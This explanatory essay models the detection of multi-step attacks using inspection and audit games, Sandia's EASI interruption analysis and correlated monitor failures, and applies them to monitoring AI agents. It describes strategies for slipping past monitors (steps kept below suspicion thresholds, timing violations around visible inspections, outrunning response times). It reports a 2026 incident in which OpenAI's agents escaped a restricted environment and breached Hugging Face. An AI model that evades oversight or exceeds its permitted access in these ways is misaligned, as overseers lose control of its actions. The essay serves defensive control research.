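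In a game with three periods, one inspection and a penalty of 1, the inspector shouldn't use a predictable schedule, because the inspected party would violate in a period without an inspection. The inspector also shouldn't give each period an equal chance of one third, because the inspected party could wait until the last period and violate only if the inspection has already taken place. This would succeed two times in three, with no risk of a penalty.

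The best schedule follows from working backwards. If the inspection is still available in the last period, the inspector will certainly use it then, so the inspected party will not violate. Now suppose that two periods remain and the inspector uses the inspection in the first of them with probability p. The inspected party has two options:

- Wait, and violate in the last period if the inspection has taken place, for an expected gain of p.
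- Violate now, for an expected gain of (1 − p) − p.

The two options are both worth 1/3 when p = 1/3. Any other p would make one of them worth more, so p = 1/3 is the inspector's best choice.

In the first of the three periods, violating immediately is again worth (1 − p) − p. Waiting is worth 1 if the inspection takes place now and 1/3 if it doesn't, or p + (1 − p)/3 on average. The two are equal when p = 1/4. The inspector therefore inspects in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and in the third with the remaining probability of 1/2. With any positive penalty, the last period is more likely to be inspected than each of the others. When there is only one inspection, it is 1 + b times as likely.

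The inspected party's expected gain is now 1/2, compared with 2/3 when every period had an equal chance. This is a payoff, not the probability that a violation succeeds. In equilibrium, the inspected party also acts at random, violating in the first period with probability 1/4. If the first period passes with neither an inspection nor a violation, it violates in the second with probability 1/3. Overall, it succeeds 62.5% of the time, is detected 12.5% of the time and never violates in the remaining 25%, so its expected gain is 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.5.

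### Several violations with cumulative rewards

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the game to an inspected party that intends up to k violations, with at most one in each period. Each undetected violation brings a reward, which the inspected party keeps even if the inspector detects a later violation. The rewards can differ. Someone stealing nuclear material, for example, might gain most from the theft that completes the amount needed for a bomb. The penalty for a detected violation is b times the reward it would have brought.

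Let R₁ be the reward for the first successful violation, R₂ for the second, and so on. The solution uses two sums:

S(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m − 1) + … + C(n, m)

T(n, m, k) = R₁C(n − 1, m) + R₂C(n − 2, m) + … + RₖC(n − k, m)

The inspected party's expected gain is T(n, m, k) / S(n, m). The game's value to the inspector is the same number with a minus sign, because one side's gain is the other's loss. As long as there are inspections left but too few to cover every remaining period, the inspector should inspect in the current period with probability:

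p = S(n − 1, m − 1) / S(n, m)

In the three-period example, S(3, 1) = 1 + 3 = 4 and S(2, 0) = 1, which gives the inspection probability of 1/4 found above. With one violation worth 1, T = C(2, 1) = 2 and the expected gain is 2/4. If the inspected party intends two violations worth 1 each, T = 2 + 1 = 3 and the expected gain is 3/4. If the first violation is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, as when a theft is useless until it is complete, T = 1 and the expected gain is 1/4.

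The last case resembles a multi-step attack in which only completion does harm. If detection ends the attempt but carries no further penalty, b is zero and S(n, m) reduces to C(n, m). If the final violation earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, the expected gain is C(n − k, m) / C(n, m), the same formula as for random review at the start of this section. An attacker who needs four actions out of 100 and faces five perfect inspections succeeds 81.2% of the time. The inspector's best schedule makes every set of five periods equally likely, so seeing the inspections doesn't help the attacker.

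The inspection probability p doesn't depend on the number of intended violations or their rewards. This is useful because an inspector usually can't know whether a violation took place in a period without an inspection, and so doesn't know how many remain.

The case with two periods and one inspection left shows why this works. The inspector inspects now with probability p, and the next violation brings a reward r if missed or a penalty f if caught. Waiting is worth pr, and violating now is worth (1 − p)r − pf. These are equal when p = 1 / (2 + f/r), so p depends only on the ratio of penalty to reward. If this ratio is b for every violation, the inspector can use the same p throughout.

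Von Stengel proved that the schedule doesn't depend on the number of violations only if penalties are proportional to rewards in this way. Suppose instead that the penalty is always 1, but the reward is 1 for the first violation and 10 for the second. With two periods left, the inspector should inspect with probability 33% if the first violation is still to come and 48% if it has already succeeded, but the inspector doesn't know which. For longer games, von Stengel found no intuitive explanation of the result, only the algebra.

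Real audits often violate two of the model's other assumptions, with opposite effects:

- **Perfect detection.** An inspection always reveals a violation in the same period. Reviewers who recognise only 80% of harmful actions would catch fewer attacks than the formulas imply.
- **Visible inspections.** The inspected party knows when each inspection has taken place. If inspections were secret in the three-period example, the inspector could give each period a one-third chance, and the violator's expected gain would fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

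In the model, an inspector also can't discover a violation from an earlier period, whereas reviewers of an agent's actions can often go back through its logs.

### Committing to a random policy

An inspector may do better by announcing the inspection probabilities in advance, as long as each random draw stays secret. The survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this inspector leadership. The announcement helps when a detected violation harms both sides, as it does when the inspector mainly wants to prevent violations. The inspector keeps the same schedule as without the announcement, but the inspected party now obeys the rules until the inspections run out.

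Suppose the inspector in the three-period example loses half as much from a detected violation as from a successful one. By von Stengel's formulas, commitment reduces the inspector's expected loss from 0.8 to 0.5. The inspected party gains 0.5 on average in both cases, but under commitment it never violates while it could be detected.

Audit games apply the same idea to the choice of what to inspect. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) introduced a version in which a defender can audit only one of several targets and commits to a probability of auditing each. The attacker learns these probabilities and attacks the target with the highest expected gain. Control evaluations have a similar order of play when the blue team fixes its safeguards before the red team plans an attack.

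Suppose a hospital employee would gain 4 from secretly reading a celebrity's medical record and 2 from reading a neighbour's, and gains nothing if the hospital audits that record. The hospital can audit only one of the two. If it always audits the celebrity's record, the employee reads the neighbour's and gains 2. If it tosses a fair coin to decide which to audit, the employee reads the celebrity's record and again gains 2 on average. If it audits the celebrity's record two times in three and the neighbour's otherwise, the employee gains 4/3 on average from reading either one, which is the lowest the hospital can achieve.

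Adding a penalty of 2 for a detected violation would change the best audit probabilities to 60% and 40% and reduce the employee's expected gain to 0.4. In the model by Blocki and colleagues, the defender chooses both the audit probabilities and the level of punishment, but harsher punishment has drawbacks, such as a fearful workplace.

If a team spends its whole audit budget on the actions with the highest suspicion scores, an attacker whose steps all score below the threshold would face no review. Auditing a random sample of the remaining actions prevents this. If reviewers read 5% of unflagged actions, picked individually, and recognised 80% of the harmful ones, a step that the monitor never flags would have a 4% chance of detection. They would catch an attack with ten such steps about a third of the time.

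Yan and colleagues studied how auditors should choose between types of alert, such as a doctor opening the record of someone else's patient. If auditors always start with the most serious type, a violator can choose a type they rarely reach. The proposed policy therefore randomises the order in which auditors work through the types and limits the time spent on each. The chance of detecting an attack is then roughly the chance that it raises an alert of a given type, multiplied by the share of alerts of that type that auditors examine. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. On hospital and credit data, the approximate policies Yan and colleagues tested did better than policies that ignored the attacker's response.

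The chance of catching a step also depends on who reviews it. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to examine some targets. If a reviewer can't read a programming language, giving them five reviews a day doesn't raise the chance of catching a step written in that language.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents the most pessimistic of these models, in which people may lie to obtain a benefit or a loan. When applicants have several equally good responses to an audit policy, the model assumes they choose the one that is worst for the auditor. The auditor therefore has to audit slightly more often than the rate at which lying and honesty are equally good for applicants. There may be no exactly optimal policy, since a slightly smaller excess can always be better, but Das and colleagues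 give a fast method for getting as close as desired. They also found that, under certain assumptions, adjusting the audit probabilities after seeing the overall pattern of claims is no better than fixing them in advance.

Security agencies have used randomised policies of this kind. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites vehicle checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and the assignment of air marshals to international flights. The paper's model adds warnings, which tell some users that the hospital may investigate if they go on to open a record. In experiments with 10 million real accesses to patient records, auditing with warnings gave the auditor better results than auditing without them, because a warning could deter a violator before the harm was done.

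Most audit games let each attacker make only one violation, so they give a detection chance for a single step. A defender facing multi-step attacks also has to consider how many steps each route needs. If a four-step route has a 10% detection chance at every step, the attacker gets through unnoticed 66% of the time. A one-step route would need a 34% detection chance to be equally risky for the attacker. Its single step should therefore receive more than three times as much review as any step on the longer route.

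## When does detection come too late?

The probability that somebody notices an attack is one minus the product of the chances of missing each step. This can be higher than the probability that the safeguards prevent the harm, because an alarm helps only if somebody can still act on it.

Suppose the embezzler makes one false entry a day, and the colleague has the same unequal chances of spotting them as before: 10%, 30%, 5% and 40%. The colleague spots at least one entry in 64% of thefts. But if the colleague checks the books each evening, and the money leaves the account within an hour of the fourth entry, the false payment, then only the first three entries give the firm a chance to stop the theft. The colleague spots at least one of those in 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95, or 40%, of thefts. In another 24%, the colleague notices only the payment, after the money has gone. These thefts still count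 as unnoticed completions, but the product of all four miss chances leaves them out.

### Timely detection

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have dealt with this problem for decades. A perfect alarm on a fence won't prevent sabotage if the guards need ten minutes to arrive and the saboteur needs five to finish. In the 1970s, Sandia, a US national laboratory that works on nuclear security, developed a method based on comparing these two times. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented it as the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. The method, which could run on a programmable pocket calculator, estimates the chance that guards can respond in time to interrupt a particular sequence of actions.

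Snell and Bingham (1989), in *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm*, set out the model's main terms:

- The response time is how long the guards take to deploy and interrupt the intruders after correctly assessing an alarm.
- The critical detection point is the last point on the intruders' route at which they still need more time to finish than the guards need to respond.
- The probability of interruption is the chance that the site's safeguards detect the intruders at or before that point.

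An analyst finds the critical detection point by working backwards from the end of the route, adding up the delays from barriers and distances until the total exceeds the response time. If the whole route takes less time than the response, the probability of interruption is zero, however good the sensors are.

A route with more alarms can be weaker if they go off too late. Suppose one route has a single sensor, five minutes before the end of the attack, with a 60% chance of detecting an intruder. Another has four independent sensors, all in the last minute, with a 50% chance each. An intruder on the second route sets off at least one alarm 94% of the time. But if the guards need two minutes to respond, they can interrupt 60% of attacks on the first route and none on the second.

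The model assumes a determined attacker. Sasser (1978) says in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics* that guards must learn of a "resolute" attempt while they still have time to interrupt it. An intruder who fled at the sound of an alarm would be easier to stop than the model implies.

### Sandia's seven-step example

In training slides from Sandia, Snell (2014) works through an attack on a pump inside a nuclear facility. The guards need 120 seconds to respond. The last column shows how much time the saboteur still needs at the point where each step might set off an alarm.

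| Step | Detection chance | Duration | Time left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Climb the fence | 0.1 | 6 s | 257 s |
| 2. Run across the grounds | 0.1 | 4 s | 250 s |
| 3. Blow open a door | 0.6 | 80 s | 205 s |
| 4. Run through the building | 0.1 | 5 s | 165 s |
| 5. Cut through a wall | 0.7 | 110 s | 105 s |
| 6. Run to the pump | 0 | 5 s | 50 s |
| 7. Sabotage the pump | 1 | 50 s | 50 s |

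The seventh step always raises an alarm, so the product of all seven miss chances is zero and no attack goes unnoticed. But the fourth step is the critical detection point. An alarm at the wall leaves the guards 105 seconds, which is 15 too few. The probability of interruption depends only on the first four steps:

P(interruption) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 71%

In the other 29% of attacks, the first alarm comes too late for the guards to reach the pump before the saboteur finishes. The guards may know about the attack while it is still under way, so these cases aren't unnoticed completions, and a count of how attempts end needs a separate entry for them.

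Snell's figures also show how the result would change with a different response time:

| Response time | Steps that count | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 100 s | First five | 91% |
| 120 s | First four | 71% |
| 180 s | First three | 68% |
| 240 s | First two | 19% |
| 300 s | None | 0% |

Slowing the guards' response from two minutes to three hardly changes the probability of detecting the intruder in time, because only the weak sensor inside the building then triggers too late. With a four-minute response, the door alarm also triggers too late, and the probability falls by 49 percentage points because that alarm contributed most of it.

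With a 120-second response, a better sensor on the wall would not help. A barrier between the wall and the pump that took 20 seconds to get through would raise the probability of interruption from 71% to 91%, because an alarm at the wall would then leave 125 seconds for the response. The same barrier at the fence would not help, because it would delay the saboteur before the alarm at the wall rather than after it.

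### Allowing for variation in the times

With a fixed critical detection point, every alarm counts as either in time or too late. But an alarm after that point can still be in time if the guards are quick or the saboteur struggles with a lock. EASI allows for this by giving each duration an average and a standard deviation, which measures how much the duration varies.

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, give the calculation. The chance that a sensor alerts the guards is the chance that it detects the intruder multiplied by the chance that the message gets through:

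P(A) = P(D) × P(C)

The guards arrive in time if the intruder's remaining time is longer than their response time. EASI assumes that both times are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, so the difference between them does too. If μ is the average difference and σ is its standard deviation, the chance of arriving in time after an alarm is approximately:

P(R | A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7μ/σ))

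The guards' chance of responding in time is 50% when the time they need equals, on average, the time they have. It approaches 100% as their margin grows and 0% as they fall further behind.

In Bennett and Sasser's first example, a saboteur crosses open ground watched by a camera and then breaks through two doors with alarms. The guards take four minutes on average to respond, and messages reach them 90% of the time.

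| Sensor | Detection chance | Chance that it alerts the guards | Average time left | Chance of arriving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.3 | 27% | 7.6 minutes | Almost 100% |
| First door | 0.97 | 87% | 3.6 minutes | 13% |
| Second door | 0.97 | 87% | 0.1 minutes | Almost 0% |

The guards receive at least one alarm in 99% of attacks, but the probability of interruption is only 35%. The camera accounts for 27 percentage points of this. The other 8 come from attacks that the camera misses and the first door detects, where the guards still arrive in time because they are quick or the saboteur is slow. A strict cut-off would have counted the first door's contribution as zero.

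Bennett and Sasser then changed one input at a time. Raising the camera's detection chance from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the probability of interruption to 75%. With the original camera, cutting the response time to two minutes increased it to 91%, because the alarm on the first door then almost always came early enough.

These results are only as reliable as the routes and figures used to produce them. Bennett noted that the method's usefulness depends on how well the user can identify the important sequences of actions and find data that reflect the conditions those sequences would create.

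### The general sum

The same reasoning works for any set of detection opportunities. Let dᵢ be the detection chance at opportunity i, and let rᵢ be the chance that a response to an alarm there would stop the attack. The probability that the defenders stop the attack is:

P(stopped) = d₁r₁ + (1 − d₁)d₂r₂ + (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)d₃r₃ + …

Each term is the probability that the attack is first noticed at that opportunity, multiplied by the chance that the response succeeds. If every response succeeded, the sum would equal one minus the product of the chances of missing the attack at each opportunity. If responses always succeeded up to the critical detection point and never after it, the sum would equal the 71% from the seven-step example.

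Snell applies the formula to five opportunities with detection chances of 0.35, 0.10, 0.75, 0.20 and 0.50. For each one, he multiplies the chance that the guards arrive in time by the chance that they then defeat the intruders. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 attacks.

| Opportunity | First noticed here | Guards arrive in time | Guards then win | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
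| 1 | 350 | 95% | 90% | 299 |
| 2 | 65 | 95% | 90% | 56 |
| 3 | 439 | 50% | 90% | 197 |
| 4 | 29 | 10% | 70% | 2 |
| 5 | 59 | 2% | 70% | 1 |
| Total | 942 | | | 555 |

The defenders notice about 94% of attacks but stop only about 56%. The third opportunity accounts for most of the gap. It has the best sensor, but by then the intruders need about as much time to finish as the guards need to respond, so the guards arrive too late in half of the attacks detected there.

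Guards who arrive in time must also defeat the intruders. Snell estimates that ten guards would defeat seven intruders 90% of the time, so for the seven-step attack the chance of stopping the sabotage is 0.71 × 0.9, or 64%. Four guards would defeat the same seven intruders only 6% of the time, even if they always arrived early. He also divides the chance of detection into the chance that a sensor goes off and the chance that somebody correctly judges the alarm to be real.

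When analysts lack reliable numbers, they sometimes use ratings from "very low" to "very high". Snell describes a method that rates each opportunity by its weakest factor and the whole system by its best opportunity. This gives "medium" for the five opportunities above, which is consistent with 56%. But Snell warns that the ratings can be badly wrong when there are more than three or four steps. Six independent checks, each with a 35% chance of detecting an attack, would be rated "low" overall, although together they would detect 92% of attacks.

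### Simulating many attacks

EASI produces a single number and doesn't show how uncertain it is. Ozkutuk and Chirayath addressed this in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. They ran 100,000 simulated attacks on a hypothetical nuclear research institute whose guards took an average of 700 seconds to respond. The program drew the detection chances at random around their expected values. It also calculated the critical detection point separately for each route instead of fixing it at the same layer of protection for every attack.

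Intruders who chose their route at random had a probability of interruption of 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.07. For intruders who knew the site's layout, its protection and the critical detection point, it was 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Help from an insider made more difference. With normally distributed detection chances, the results for the well-informed intruders were:

| What the insider disabled | Probability of interruption |
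|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 ± 0.06 |
| Detection | 0.81 ± 0.07 |
| Delay | 0.77 ± 0.06 |
| Both | 0.73 ± 0.06 |

Removing delay weakened protection more than removing detection did. Spending more on sensors didn't reliably help, since designs costing about $28,000 could have a probability of interruption of 0.98 or 0.6.

Ozkutuk and Chirayath tried three types of distribution for the detection chances, and the averages hardly changed. However, the ranges show only the variation they put into the simulation. If a sensor's expected detection chance is too high, running more simulations won't reveal the mistake.

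### Holding an action or checking it afterwards

For a software agent, the point by which an attack must be detected depends on whether a check comes before or after the action. Some checks hold an action until a reviewer approves it, while others examine what the agent has already done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate protections.

If a check holds an action until it has been reviewed, a reviewer who recognises the action as harmful can always stop it, so detection is in time even at the last step of the attack. If the check comes after the action has run, the agent keeps working while the action waits for review, the monitor reads it, someone judges the alarm and someone stops the agent. The response time includes all of these stages.

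These delays can add up to an hour or more. OpenAI is moving towards checking some of its internal activity at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit. With checks every 30 minutes, a harmful action at a random moment would go unchecked for 15 minutes on average and 30 at most. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. An attack that takes only a few minutes from its first suspicious action might therefore be over before anyone intervened, even if the monitor recognised every step.

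Whether detection comes in time depends on the agent's speed as well as the monitor's accuracy. Suppose an attack has ten steps, a monitor has an independent 20% chance of detecting each one as it finishes, and stopping the agent takes 25 minutes from then. The monitor detects at least one step in 89% of attacks, however fast the agent works. If each step takes ten minutes, an alarm at the seventh step leaves 30 minutes and an alarm at the eighth leaves only 20. Only alarms at the first seven steps come in time, so the probability of interrupting the attack is 1 − 0.8^7, or 79%. If each step takes four minutes, only alarms at the first three steps come in time, and the probability is 49%. At two minutes per step, the whole attack takes 20 minutes, so the probability is zero.

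A detection chance measured with a slow model may not apply to a faster one. A control evaluation needs to record when each alarm occurs, how much longer the attack would take, and how quickly the developer can respond.

Holding every action for approval would solve the timing problem, but it would also delay the agent's harmless actions. A developer could instead hold only actions that would do serious or irreversible harm. In the example with two-minute steps, holding the last step for a review that recognises 80% of harmful actions would raise the probability of interruption from zero to 80%. This works only if the developer knows which action completes the harm and the attacker has no other way to cause it.

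The calculation also needs a clear definition of when the harm is complete. Snell and Bingham distinguish between sabotage, which guards must stop before the intruders reach their target, and theft, which they can still stop while the thieves are leaving. Similarly, a daily check could catch a harmful change that an agent inserts into a program a week before its release, but it would come too late if the agent deleted the only copy of a file.

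### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how far apart a warning, a response and an explanation can be. These are the main dates in OpenAI's account:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet from a restricted environment | 46 days before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | 14 days before |
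| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | 6 days before |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after repairs | 3 days before |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers | |
| 19 July | A security alert leads to a wider investigation | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the breach | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement | 10 days after |

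Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert. The journalists Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of the damage within 13 hours. A response that took an hour might have prevented most of it. The alert on 19 July came more than a week after the breach began, too late to prevent any of that damage.

But late detection was only part of the problem. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. After the alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In terms of Snell's sum, these warnings came early enough, but the people who received them did not recognise how serious they were. If every alarm counted as a success, both warnings would have counted as successes.

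Stopping the evaluation in June might not have prevented the breach, because the agents found new ways to reach the internet after the repairs in July. OpenAI concluded only that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Poor coverage also contributed. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these evaluations, so they had no chance of detecting any step of this attack.

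### What a replay can and can't test

OpenAI later ran its expanded monitoring system on the recorded activity to see when it would have raised an alarm. Business Today reports that in this test the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI allows its staff half an hour to rule out a false alarm, so staff who followed that rule would have had plenty of time to stop the agents.

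The replay is good evidence about the timing of an alert, but it doesn't test what people would have done next. The staff who received the alert in June, two weeks before the breach, let the evaluation continue. To estimate the chance of a successful response, OpenAI would have to send realistic alerts to staff who didn't know they were being tested and measure how often and how quickly they stopped the agent.

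Hindsight can also make a monitor look better than it would be against a new attack. OpenAI used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitor better at recognising the types of behaviour involved. Success on a recording of the same incident doesn't show how well a monitor would recognise behaviour nobody had studied. A single incident also can't provide a detection rate, and replaying it doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise during ordinary work.

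The agents in a recording can't react to the new safeguards. Real agents might behave differently if they knew about the monitoring, or might continue by another route after staff blocked the first one.

A case from September gives some evidence about people as well as monitors. Business Today reports that a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. Because this was a real response to a new event, the case avoids several of the replay's weaknesses. But it is only one success, and, as with the fraud records, cases that nobody noticed would not be reported.

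## What happens when a missed step makes the next miss more likely?

When one miss makes the next more likely, an attack is more likely to go unnoticed than the product of the average miss chances would indicate. The difference was small for two false entries in the earlier example of 1,000 firms, but it grows with the number of steps. Suppose a monitor has the same detection chances as the colleagues in those firms, 40% per step in half of all attacks and zero in the other half. The average miss chance is then 80% per step, which over five steps gives 0.8^5, or 33%, of attacks going unnoticed. The true share is 54%, because the monitor misses every attack in the half it cannot detect and 0.6^5, or 8%, of those in the other half.

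| Steps | True share unnoticed | Share calculated from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 68% | 64% |
| 5 | 54% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 11% |
| 20 | 50% | 1% |

Among attacks that have gone unnoticed so far, the chance of detection falls from 20% at the first step to 15%, 11%, 7% and 5% at the next four, because a growing share of them are invisible. Multiplying the chances of missing each step gives the correct 54% chance that all five steps go undetected.

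An early miss can also cause a later one, because a reviewer who has approved an odd action may regard a similar action as normal the next time. Giving each step to a new reviewer would help if the first approval biased later judgements. Test results could look the same if no reviewer could recognise that kind of attack, but then new reviewers would not help.

Smaller differences between attacks cause smaller errors, but the relative error still grows with the number of steps. If the chance of detecting each step is 10% in half of attacks and 30% in the rest, 38% of attacks go unnoticed over five steps, compared with the 33% calculated from the average chance of 20%. Over twenty steps, 6% go unnoticed instead of 1%.

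Even a rare blind spot can account for most of the long attacks that go unnoticed. Suppose the monitor has a 50% chance of noticing each step in 95% of attacks and notices nothing in the other 5%. If every step were missed independently at the average rate of 52.5%, 0.16% of ten-step attacks would go unnoticed. The true figure is 5.1%, about 30 times higher, and adding more steps would not bring it below 5%.

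### Why the average understates the risk

This error always goes in the same direction if each attack is equally visible at all its steps. Let M be the chance of missing any one step of an attack, which differs between attacks, and let m be the average of M across attacks. An attack with k steps goes unnoticed with probability M^k, so the true share of unnoticed attacks is the average of M^k, which is never less than m^k.

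For two steps, the proof needs only a little algebra. The square (M − m)² can't be negative, so neither can its average. Expanding it gives:

average of (M − m)² = average of M² − 2m × m + m² = average of M² − m²

The left side is the variance of M, which measures how much the attacks differ. The share of unnoticed two-step attacks is therefore m² plus the variance. In the first example, M is 0.6 or 1, so the variance is 0.04 and the share is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%.

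For any larger number of steps, the proof compares the curve M^k with a straight line:

1. Draw the line that touches the curve at m. Its height is m^k + km^(k − 1) × (M − m).
2. The curve gets steeper as M increases. It rises faster than the line to the right of m and falls more slowly to the left, so it never goes below the line.
3. Average the height of the line over all attacks. The average of M − m is zero, so only m^k remains.
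4. Since M^k is at least as high as the line for every attack, its average is at least m^k.

With m = 0.8 and k = 5, the line's height is −0.08 at M = 0.6 and 0.74 at M = 1, for an average of 0.33. The curve's height is 0.08 and 1 at the same points, for an average of 0.54. The two averages would be equal only if every attack had the same miss chance. This result is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any curve that bends upwards.

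Multiplying the average miss rates can instead overstate the share of attacks that go unnoticed, if attacks that are hard to notice at one step are easy to notice at another. Suppose half of attacks have a 40% chance of detection at the first step and none at the second, while the rest have the reverse. The average is again 20% at each step, so multiplying the miss rates gives 64% unnoticed. The true figure is 60%, because each attack has a 40% chance of being detected at one step and no chance at the other.

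### Formulas from human error

Nuclear engineers have long needed to estimate how one human error affects the next. An operator who misreads one gauge may be more likely to misread the gauge beside it. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, from Sandia National Labs, provides methods for including such errors in risk assessments. Its Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance of failing a task after failing the previous one.

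The table applies these formulas to a monitor, where k is the chance of missing a step when there is no dependence. The last two columns assume that k is 0.8 and that the level of dependence is the same after every miss.

| Dependence | Miss chance after a miss | With k = 0.8 | Five steps unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.80 | 33% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.81 | 34% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.83 | 38% |
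| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.90 | 52% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The first step has no earlier miss to depend on, so the result for high dependence is 0.8 × 0.9^4, or 52%.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five formulas into one:

P(miss after a miss) = a + (1 − a)k

Here a, the degree of dependence, is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for these values and recommended revising them when data became available. Engineers have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

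Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure a, using records of students who operated a simulated nuclear plant. The estimates range from 20% to 100% across the eight pairs of actions they list. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials, and a student failed at both actions in only one or two of those.

The estimates also depend heavily on the assumed baseline failure rate, k. Yang and Park set k at 0.001, a standard value from another method, because they could not observe errors free of dependence. But students failed one of the actions in a third of trials. Using that rate as the baseline would reduce the action's estimated dependence on an earlier one from 53% to about 30%. The lower estimate may be too low, since the failure rate of one third already includes the effects of earlier errors.

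A red team could estimate a monitor's value of *a* by comparing how likely it is to miss a step after a miss with how likely it is to miss the same step without that history. But one value of *a* may not describe a whole attack. The mixture of visible and invisible attacks and THERP's high dependence give similar chances of missing all the steps in a five-step attack, 54% and 52%, but for ten steps the chances are 50% and 31%. The gap grows because THERP keeps the detection chance at 10% after the first miss, while in the mixture it continues to fall towards zero.

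### When several monitors miss the same step

Dependence also matters when several monitors examine the same action. If three monitors each miss 20% of attack steps and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same step 0.8% of the time. But some steps may be hard for every monitor. Suppose a fifth of steps are hard, and each monitor misses 80% of the hard steps and 5% of the easy ones. Each monitor still misses 20% overall, but all three miss the same step about 10% of the time, roughly 13 times as often.

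The theory comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Researchers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why their mistakes may be related even if the teams never communicate.

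Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

This is the same formula as for two-step attacks, with inputs in place of attacks and programs in place of steps. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Programs that rarely fail don't necessarily fail independently, since their few failures may all be on the same inputs.

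Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they actually do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. So when one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much a majority vote would help, using a made-up but plausible distribution of difficulty. Five programs voting together failed about 100 times less often than one. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 100,000 times. Reducing the chance of failure below one in a billion took 17 programs, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent.

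Adding programs can make a majority vote worse if more than half of them tend to fail on the same inputs. Monitors avoid this problem if a single alarm triggers a review, because an extra monitor can't increase the chance that all of them miss a step. But it can add false alarms that use up the audit budget.

A developer can try to reduce shared failures by deliberately making the monitors different. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model by Littlewood and Miller in which the teams have to use different methods, so an input may be hard for one team and easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both. If the covariance is negative, two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, one monitor might check an agent's code and another its network traffic, and each might detect what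 the other misses, but the developer would need to test whether they do.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Working alone, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student's program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

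Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs.

But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. The test statistic Knight and Leveson report implies that this would have happened only about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together. These shared failures involved programs written by students at both universities, so contact between classmates could not explain them.

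About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

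The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students. In Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight &amp; Leveson Experiment*, the original researchers answer the main objections:

- **Poor methods.** The critics said that students working without a common development method had produced weak programs. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed only 0.07% of the time on average, less often than those in the critics' own experiments that had published failure rates.
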